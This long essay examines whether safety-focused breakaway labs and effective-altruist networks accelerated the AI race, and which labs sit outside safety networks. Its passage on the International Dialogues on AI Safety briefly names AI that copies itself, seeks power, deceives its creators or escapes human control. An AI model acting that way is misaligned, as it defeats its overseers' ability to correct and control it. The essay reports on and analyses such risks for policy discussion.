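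However, some of Anthropic's founders had already done this kind of research at OpenAI, so part of what looks like copying may have been OpenAI rebuilding what it lost when they left.

Thinking Machines, another breakaway lab, provides clearer evidence. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access to a model in stages, starting with people who defend computer systems. It cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare defences. The citation documents borrowing from a competitor, although Thinking Machines could have learned everything it needed from public announcements.

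In *Anthropic*, Matuschak criticises *Core views on AI safety* for not explaining why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, and for barely discussing the incentives that would push Anthropic's own founders, funders and employees to move faster. Dubach adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it takes more of their revenue.

The revenue incentive Dubach describes could also favor safety. Many large businesses prefer Claude to its rivals, and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping to win them. If customers will pay for a safer product, competitors have a strong reason to offer one. But this applies only to safety that customers want, such as a model that resists misuse, and customers don't pay Anthropic to delay its next model.

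### From a delayed chatbot to the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had started deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

Anthropic showed real restraint by giving up a chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. This probably delayed the commercial race by no more than a few months, since OpenAI had made no matching promise and launched when it was ready. Dozens of former colleagues already connected the two companies, but those ties did not obviously extend the delay.

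By April 2026 Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in at least one dangerous area. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws, across every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance. Restricting access was a sensible precaution, and another lab might have been less careful if it had built such a model first. But Anthropic had also created the danger it was guarding against, and had shown every competitor that such a model was possible, which it can't conceal by keeping research papers private.

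Anthropic's business grew with its models. Fortune put the company's valuation at $183 billion when describing its success with big companies. AllMind's later *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives a valuation of $965 billion and annualised revenue of $47 billion, the revenue figure Anthropic stated in May 2026. Anthropic then filed a confidential draft prospectus for a public share sale, and according to To Vima it was racing to go public before OpenAI. It would be hard to show that such a company is still 75% public good, though Amodei never said how he would measure that.

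*Core views on AI safety*, published in 2023, set a better test. It said that if making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. The company promised to act as if this might be true until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science said the company still had no plan for aligning superintelligence. By then Anthropic had raised the alarm, as promised, and Amodei was about to call for a slowdown. Anthropic had also kept building more capable models. The document allowed this, but it is difficult to distinguish from what an ordinary competitor would do.

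### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Two later breakaways from OpenAI made different choices about how much to sell and how much to share:

| | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2021 | 2024 | Announced in 2025 |
| Main aim | Safety research on frontier models | One product, a safe superintelligence | AI that customers can adapt |
| Valuation | $965 billion (2026) | $32 billion (2025) | $12 billion (2025), seeking up to $40 billion |
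| Products | Claude | None | Inkling models, Tinker customisation service |
| What rivals can copy | Safety research and policies | Nothing so far | Models, code and testing methods |

A month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former Apple executive (Hetzner, 2024). Sutskever said he meant "safe" as nuclear engineers use the word, not as social media companies do, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. In its founding statement, which appears in Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*, it argued that this would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

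Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has about $8 billion in funding and roughly 50 employees, or around $160 million per employee, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* The funding includes $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, though Verdict notes that this figure comes from Bloomberg and Nvidia didn't confirm it. The deal will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. SSI still hasn't released a model, product or paper. FutureSearch gives an 8% chance that it will release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

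SSI has avoided most of the pressure to launch products, but it has also given up most ways of influencing other labs. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested after getting rare access to SSI's research, so a chip supplier has seen work that safety researchers at rival labs have not. Those labs can't copy SSI's approach if it is safer, or warn the company if it isn't. SSI's secrecy would also make a joint slowdown harder to verify, because rivals can't judge its progress from its products. Sutskever has softened the original plan a little, saying that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release.

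Thinking Machines is closer to an ordinary company. By February 2025, Mira Murati had recruited about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI, according to Contrary Research. The company promises to prevent misuse of its models, share its methods for building safe systems, and help outside researchers with code and data. But safety is only one of its aims, alongside customisation and open science.

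Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 with weights that anyone can download. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company admitted Inkling wasn't the strongest model available. Four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, tested it before release. Thinking Machines also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, to see what someone could do after removing the safeguards. It found no significant danger beyond that of open models people could already download.

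That is a reasonable standard for one release, but it could fail over many. If each company may publish a model 5% more dangerous than the best one already available, the danger would double after 15 such releases, even though every company had followed the rule. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will need to change as its models near the frontier, and plans to publish more detailed conditions for stopping.

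Thinking Machines has struggled to keep its staff. Meta approached more than a dozen of its researchers in 2025. Several more left in January 2026, including the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) presents the departures as part of a cutthroat struggle for talent. A third of the team had left by November, according to Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Investors were still interested, and the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion. It launched another model, Inkling 2 Small, on November 5, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*.

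Breakaway labs also depend on companies that profit from faster AI development. Nvidia has invested in SSI and Thinking Machines, and has agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least a gigawatt of computing systems, enough to train frontier models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, backs SSI, and Google was an early investor in Anthropic. Founders who leave a lab because they dislike its priorities still need billions of dollars from investors who expect growth.

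### The case against another lab

A new lab makes mutual restraint harder even if its founders are careful. In the stag hunt with four labs, each lab must be about 87% confident that each rival will hold back before doing so is worthwhile. A fifth lab that is no more predictable than the others raises that threshold to about 90%. If everyone is certain that the newcomer will hold back, the threshold for the other three rivals stays at 87%. Even a perfectly careful newcomer doesn't help unless it changes how the existing labs behave or what they expect from one another. Much of the case for Anthropic therefore rests on the "race to the top", the idea that its example will push other labs to be safer.

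Breakaways can also damage trust, because they often begin with a quarrel. To Vima reports that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he and Altman wouldn't join hands when the other leaders did. Their employees may still be friends, but Amodei and Altman, who fell out, would both have to approve a slowdown.

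Departures can also weaken caution at the lab left behind. All three breakaways took people from OpenAI who had worked on safety or pressed for it: Amodei and his colleagues, then Sutskever, then Lilian Weng. The first exit also affected OpenAI's board, as Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, gave up his seat in 2021.

OpenAI partly replaced the people it lost. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead its alignment work, and Helen Toner joined the board later that year. The company still studies how to control AI that improves itself, and its *Hello World* introduced a blog for early results from that research. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how intelligent AI can become, with safeguards in place before each increase. The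 departures didn't end concern about safety at OpenAI, but Leike and Toner both eventually left after losing arguments there, and more allies might have helped them.

### If they had stayed

Anthropic's defenders can reply that if its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have made it more powerful as well as more careful. The same team had worked out scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and data, and had led the effort to train GPT-3. With them, OpenAI might have built stronger models sooner and faced weaker competition. A lab with a long lead has room to slow down, but it can also ignore everyone else, and the events of 2023 suggest that OpenAI's board could not have forced it to be cautious.

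It is also doubtful that the founders could have changed OpenAI from inside. The 2017 proposal for coordinating AI companies, for example, turned into a plan for selling AI to governments. But Altman wanted Amodei to stay, and a research chief who reported directly to the board would have had unusual power. OpenAI's leaders might have listened to a group they couldn't easily replace, especially if its members had threatened to leave together and been willing to stay if OpenAI met their demands.

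To settle the question, historians would need to know whether competition from Claude made OpenAI release models earlier, which safety requests OpenAI refused before the split, and whether another company would have filled Anthropic's place. Internal launch plans and board papers could answer the first two, but the public evidence is mostly interviews, release dates and job changes. ChatGPT came out before Claude, so Anthropic wasn't needed to start the commercial race, and Google and Meta already had the money and researchers to compete. Anthropic probably affected the race's speed more once it was winning customers from OpenAI.

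SSI and Thinking Machines can't provide the missing comparison because both were founded when the race was already intense. They suggest that a breakaway lab has trouble influencing its rivals without also competing with them. SSI has put little commercial pressure on other labs and, as far as is known, hasn't spread any safety practices to them. Anthropic has influenced other labs' safety practices far more, while also putting far more pressure on them to move quickly.

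## Did close-knit safety communities help start the AI race?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with people who feared what advanced AI might do. Critics, some from the same circles, blame those people for helping to start the race. They argue a small community gave the three companies their early belief that human-level AI was possible, along with introductions, money, staff and methods. Its best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, who has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could kill everyone, according to TIME. The people around him called themselves rationalists or, later, effective altruists.

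The charge combines three claims: that the companies would never have existed without these networks, that the networks made advanced AI arrive sooner, and that people who knew and distrusted one another competed harder than strangers would have. Each could be true without the others. For example, if Google would have built the same systems by the same date, the networks could have created OpenAI without speeding up AI.

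### DeepMind's early investors

In 2010, when few people were interested in AI, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. That summer Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on smarter-than-human AI organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and pitched to Thiel at a party at Thiel's San Francisco house. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in the founders' company, DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety research, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

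Hassabis met Elon Musk about two years later, at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that humanity could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had never considered this danger. The warning led him to invest in DeepMind soon afterwards to stay close to the technology, and he became one of the company's richest backers.

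Musk may then have helped to sell DeepMind to Google. *Book review*, a 2026 essay on Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, notes that Musk bragged about his investment to Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, but Hassabis sold it to Google for $650 million, mainly because Google could supply enough computing power.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

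*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes founders' emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. A month later he suggested starting with seven to ten people and making safety "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

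Anthropic's founders later reasoned about OpenAI in much the same way. The argument is hard to refute for any one lab, but each group that acts on it gives the next group more reason to think AI is inevitable.

Musk gave a more personal explanation in April 2026, when he testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page meant someone who favours humans over future digital life. But Metz and colleagues date the insult to Musk's birthday party in July 2015, and by then Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. The insult may have hardened his resolve, but it can't have been the source of the idea. Musk has also said that his friendship with Page ended over OpenAI itself, especially the recruiting of Ilya Sutskever from Google (Fortune, 2023), which puts the break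 after the project had begun.

Altman testified that OpenAI's founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The trial didn't establish whose account was right. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

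Safety researchers were involved in OpenAI from the beginning. Months before its launch in December 2015, Sam Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss starting a lab. His guests included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, who would soon co-write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

### How much of the money came from the community?

As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, by the company's own account in Fortune (2024). Those other donors included Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, which made a grant in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board.

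The foundation may have tried to use its money to restrain OpenAI. In September 2017 an adviser to Musk relayed word from Altman that "Holden", presumably Karnofsky, was annoyed by plans to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company. He had possibly offered much more money if it stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but nobody had made a firm commitment. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, so even $100 million would have covered only a small part.

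Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, were among Anthropic's first investors. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, bought shares later.

| Company | Early backers in or near the safety community | Later commercial money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Thiel (about $2.25 million), Tallinn, Musk | Google bought it for $650 million |
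| OpenAI | Musk (under $45 million), Open Philanthropy and others (over $90 million) | $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 |
| Anthropic | Tallinn, Moskovitz, later FTX ($500 million) | $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google in 2023 |

The early money was small compared with what followed, but it came when the companies had little else to show investors. The critics' case is weakest for Anthropic, whose founders had built GPT-3 by 2021 and could probably have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, as later breakaway labs did. Sympathetic investors mainly eased the pressure on them to make a profit quickly.

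### Would the companies have existed anyway?

The critics' best quotation comes from Altman. In 2023 he called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and raised the idea of a Nobel Peace Prize for him, according to DT Next. Yudkowsky, however, said on Ezra Klein's podcast that he realised humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this" on the day OpenAI launched (Markowitz).

Altman's remark is not strong evidence by itself. He made it more than seven years after the event, about one of his fiercest critics, and in his first email to Musk about the plan he mentioned Google but not Yudkowsky. Still, setting up a nonprofit to keep AGI away from Google only made sense to someone who already believed AGI was possible and dangerous. That belief was unusual in 2015, and Yudkowsky had done a great deal to spread it.

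The best counterargument is that big companies had by then become interested in AI for their own reasons. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton instead held an auction among Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, and stopped it at $44 million so that the three could go to Google. By the end of that year Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Peter Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind, partly because he now found AI too mainstream.

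Going by these dates, Yudkowsky's introduction would have been hard to replace for only about two years, from 2010 to 2012. Without it, DeepMind might have failed, but Google would probably have hired people like DeepMind's founders and built a similar lab. This argument doesn't apply to OpenAI, though, because commercial interest explains why Google and Facebook had AI labs in 2015 but not why anybody would found a rival with no product and no plan to make one.

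The networks very probably caused OpenAI and Anthropic to exist in the form they took, and may well have been essential to DeepMind. But it is much less likely that nobody would be building frontier AI today without them.

Defenders of the networks say the replacements would have been worse, and the sale of DeepMind offers some support for this. Its founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money but refused these conditions, so the founders gave up some money for the sake of safety. The networks also put safety researchers such as Christiano and Jan Leike inside the labs, where they sometimes had a say in matters well outside research. In January 2018, when OpenAI was considering selling a cryptocurrency to raise money, Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns. OpenAI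 dropped the idea, although Musk's refusal to support it may have mattered more.

Founders' promises don't always last. Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon allows any lawful government purpose, which seems to conflict with DeepMind's first condition.

### Did advanced AI arrive sooner?

OpenAI's own researchers made the main argument that the AI race would have started anyway. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. Six months later, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. If they were right, anyone with enough chips would have got the same results. Sutskever had a reason to stress hardware because he was asking for a bigger budget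 at the time, but later progress has mostly supported his view.

In the same email, however, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 graphics processors (the chips that train neural networks), while OpenAI had 600. OpenAI still built GPT-3 and launched ChatGPT before Google had a popular chatbot, so having the chips was evidently not enough. According to *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much models would improve with size, and fell behind for a while. Somebody had to risk a large share of their chips on a single language model, and people who already took AGI seriously were more likely to do so.

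How much such a bet speeds up a breakthrough depends partly on how quickly computing power gets cheaper. Suppose a breakthrough needs a fixed amount of computing power, and one lab will spend ten times as much on it as any other. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold each year, the other labs can afford the breakthrough one year later. Sutskever expected AI hardware to speed up at about that rate for four or five years. If computing power per dollar only doubles every two years, the other labs need about 6.6 years. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, and so would rivals deciding to spend more. So even if better chips would have led to the same systems anyway, those systems might have arrived a year later or several years later.

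OpenAI's research also helped DeepMind. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had directly used an OpenAI algorithm to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Karpathy warned that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free". Learning from human preferences, which began as safety research by the two labs, later helped turn chatbots into commercial products.

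The networks, then, probably brought advanced AI forward, but the evidence doesn't show whether by months or by years. An earlier date is not bad in every respect. The public and governments began to take AI risk seriously after they had used ChatGPT, and it may be better to debate that risk while models are still fairly weak. This helps only if people use the extra time well, and progress since then has been so fast that there may not have been much extra time.

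### Did personal distrust make the rivalry worse?

On August 14, 2015, the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had demanded from Google met for the first time, at SpaceX. The meeting was intended to make DeepMind safer. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. Less than four months later, OpenAI launched with the support of both men, and Hassabis concluded that they had used what they heard to "double-cross him", in Mallaby's words.

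The distrust soon made hiring more expensive. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone he had recruited, and asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people. He objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

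Musk was exaggerating, but the disagreement was real. Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best researchers in a single careful team. Musk and Altman wanted to spread the power of AI widely so that no one person or company could control it. Supporters of each plan thought the other plan increased the danger. More conversation might not have helped, because the two sides already understood each other quite well.

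Even attempts to cooperate aroused suspicion. In January 2018 Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Musk that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Whether or not that was true, a lab that sees a rival's safety initiative this way won't learn much from it. Restraint in a stag hunt depends on each side trusting the other to hold back too, and what these men knew about one another reduced that trust.

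OpenAI's founders came to suspect each other of the same ambitions they feared in Hassabis. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they wanted to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but worried that Musk could too. They also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted. Musk replied within minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. He left in early 2018, and OpenAI urgently needed new money, which Microsoft provided in 2019. The quarrel among people who feared a Google monopoly therefore led to Google's lab having a rival backed by Microsoft.

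More splits followed. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei and others asked OpenAI's board to remove Altman before they left to found Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023. Altman told the newspaper that disagreements become more contentious the closer people's aims are.

Rumour also did damage. By Mallaby's account, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because it had heard, wrongly, that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Anthropic did have a chatbot but was holding it back out of caution. OpenAI had learned of the chatbot through an informal channel, but not of Anthropic's caution. "Once ChatGPT had been embraced by consumers, the incentives for gradualism crumbled," Mallaby writes. Google hurried out its own chatbot, Bard. Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime".

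But companies don't need a grudge to compete. Baidu and Google bid against each other for Hinton's team without any personal falling-out, and Mark Zuckerberg, who played little part in these quarrels, has spent as aggressively on researchers as anyone. The emails may also exaggerate the hostility, because they became public through the founders' court fight, and lawyers had little reason to submit friendly messages.

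Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* doubts this, pointing out that in much of Mallaby's own evidence, Altman and Musk start one for reasons unrelated to China. The emails partly support the review's point, since Musk raised China's AI ambitions with his colleagues in July 2017, when OpenAI was already a year and a half old.

The claim about distrust has the best evidence of the three, because the founders wrote down whom they feared before they knew how things would turn out. Distrust almost certainly helped turn one safety-minded lab into several, and it probably hurried some of their decisions. It explains much less about the race in 2026, because with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, the labs would have strong reasons to compete even if Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis trusted one another.

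## Which labs and researchers do these networks leave out?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the closest ties to one another. Meta employs researchers from the same circles, but its chief executive disagrees with many of them about how dangerous AI is. SpaceXAI's staff rarely appear in joint projects, and Chinese developers meet the American labs mostly at events that governments and academics organise. These gaps make a joint slowdown harder, but they do much less to stop safety knowledge from spreading.

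### Who takes part

The Singapore Consensus is a list of priorities for safety research. More than 100 researchers and officials drew it up after a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, and a second group revised it after another meeting in May 2026. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, name the contributors and their employers. Set beside two other joint projects, those lists give a rough map of who is connected:

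| Company | Authors of the 2025 paper on readable reasoning | Singapore, 2025 | Singapore, 2026 | In the Frontier Model Forum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 | 4 | 1 | Yes, through Google |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei | 0 | 0 | 1 each | No |
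| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The numbers are too small for a difference of one or two people to mean much, but the zeros form a pattern. Even xAI's single entry, Dan Hendrycks, is weak evidence of a tie, because his affiliation in the 2026 list is the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI.

Meta is better connected than the table suggests. Its 62 first-day signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* included specialists in interpretability, alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. One of them, Summer Yue, also contributed to the 2026 Singapore document, and Meta's Dawn Song sat on its steering committee. The connection is weakest among Meta's leaders. According to Axios, Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling AI.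 More contact with safety researchers might not change his mind, since he already employs many of them.

### SpaceXAI

Nobody from SpaceXAI appears in the first-day copy of the July statement, but some of its staff may have signed soon afterwards. *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), a July 30 article on the Moroccan news site Le360, lists xAI among the signatories' employers. It gives a total of 1,273 signatories, 139 more than the first-day copy, so if the article is right, at most 139 SpaceXAI employees had signed by then. The real number was probably far smaller, because other companies' staff were still signing too.

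Some possible signatories had already left xAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that half of the founding team had gone by February, including Jimmy Ba, who led the company's research and safety efforts. According to Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, more than 50 researchers and engineers have left since SpaceX bought the company, and Meta and Thinking Machines have been hiring its staff. These people presumably still know former teammates at SpaceXAI, so the company still has personal ties to other labs. But safety researchers at those labs lost an obvious contact when Ba left.

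SpaceXAI employees may also have been reluctant to sign because of who organised the statement. According to an article on Encode AI's website, one organiser, Guidelight AI Standards, co-wrote a letter in May 2026 warning SpaceX's investors about xAI's poor safety record. SpaceX was then planning to raise up to $75 billion in a share sale. An employee who signed in July would have been joining a campaign by people who had recently criticised that sale.

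Elon Musk is as well connected as anyone in AI, and his endorsement of a slower pace in September showed that a company can join a call for restraint through its leader alone. The other labs then have little except his word to go on. They can check what Google's leaders say about its plans against what dozens of acquaintances there have seen, but they have far fewer ways to check what Musk says about SpaceXAI.

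### Channels to China

Some Chinese AI leaders trained alongside people at American labs. Yang Zhilin, founder of the Beijing company Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote papers with Google researchers while he was there. Those papers were about making language models more capable, so they are evidence that he knew the researchers but not that they shared views on safety. Networks formed this way also leave out many people. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

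The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a more deliberate attempt to build ties. Four professors started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists five meetings so far:

| Meeting | What participants called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
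| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines, including a ban on AI that can copy itself, seek power or deceive its creators |
| Venice, 2024 | Developers should show their own governments that their systems won't cross such lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Cooperation against AI that escapes human control, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons |

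The proposals have become more practical over time. The Venice statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggested that countries could refuse market access to developers that ignored global standards. In London, participants warned that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks. Although their group was built on personal trust, they wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

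Signing such a statement gives a professor no power to delay a model at DeepSeek or OpenAI. Influence has to come through governments, as Haas's theory of expert communities would predict. There are some signs of this in China. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the country's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July of that year that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), credits unofficial dialogues with informing official negotiations.

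The US and Chinese governments now have their own channel. They agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), and *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in September that the dialogue was beginning. Presidents have many reasons to hold talks, so there is little basis for crediting the scientists with these.

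In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the Singapore meetings, but the Chinese contributors came only from universities and research institutes. In 2026, the list included contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. That is progress, although contributors spoke for themselves and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still missing. A company missing from one channel may appear in another. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition for international limits on dangerous AI, according to the petition's *Individual Signatories*.

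These channels are less independent of one another than they look. All four founders of the International Dialogues sat on the 14-member steering committee for the 2026 Singapore document. If a few senior scientists retired or could no longer travel, both channels would weaken at the same time.

### What an absent rival changes

In 2025 the Singapore contributors agreed on research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 they gave more prominence to helping society withstand accidents and misuse. They also added a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

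Rivals could agree on all this because they give up little by doing so. Tegmark and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts them both. Von Hippel gives a similar explanation for why chemical companies might warn one another about dioxin. For the same reason, one company's absence does little harm to the exchange. If SpaceXAI ignores a good test for deception, the test still works at Alibaba. Research priorities can spread the same way. The 2026 document includes keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable, so a concern that American and British researchers promoted in their 2025 paper now has some support from researchers at Chinese companies. That support doesn't mean the companies will follow it in training.

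The absent company may, however, be the one that most needs the knowledge. An accident there could still bring public anger on every lab.

Restraint depends much more on who is missing. In September, Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay, arguing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. If the leading labs are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of a rival's speed, the rival catches up after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. Casper and Mindermann cite estimates that open-weight models, which include leading Chinese ones, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. The leaders' lead would therefore last 6 to 24 months if they slowed to half a rival's speed, and 3 to 12 months if they stopped completely.

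A rival outside these networks therefore limits how long a slowdown can last, but a short one can still be worthwhile. The formula may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leaders. A company that learns partly by copying American models would also slow down if there were fewer new ones to copy. But the leaders have few contacts at DeepSeek who could tell them whether this would happen, and they would need to be confident of it before giving up much of their lead.

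### Does a small group define safety too narrowly?

In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised a different worry about who is missing. They argued that technical methods alone can't make AI safe, because harm also depends on the institutions and societies that use it. They didn't think any group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count or whose values AI should follow.

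In their 2024 study "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described overlapping communities with roots in effective altruism and the study of human extinction. Members meet on web forums, get career advice from one another, forecast AI progress, publish research and run prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another, help sustain the communities, and carry shared beliefs into companies, universities and government. If that is right, agreement among safety researchers at three labs is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all have learned the same assumptions in the same places.

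The Singapore documents give the critics some support. Both exclude research on AI policy, which separates technical questions from institutional ones in the way Lazar and Nelson objected to. But the charge that these researchers care only about extinction doesn't hold for the 2026 edition, which covers fake nude images, sexual abuse of children and chatbots that encourage vulnerable people's harmful beliefs, alongside weapons and loss of control. The question of who chooses the agenda is harder to answer, since the contributors came from only 13 countries.

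One argument for a small group with similar members is that people are franker with those they know. Victor Weisskopf got a hearing in Paris in 1939 because he was a friend of Hans Halban, and a committee representing every interest would hardly have managed it. This is a good reason to let a few specialists swap test results, but a poor reason to let them decide what to test for, since that decision doesn't require secrecy or much trust.

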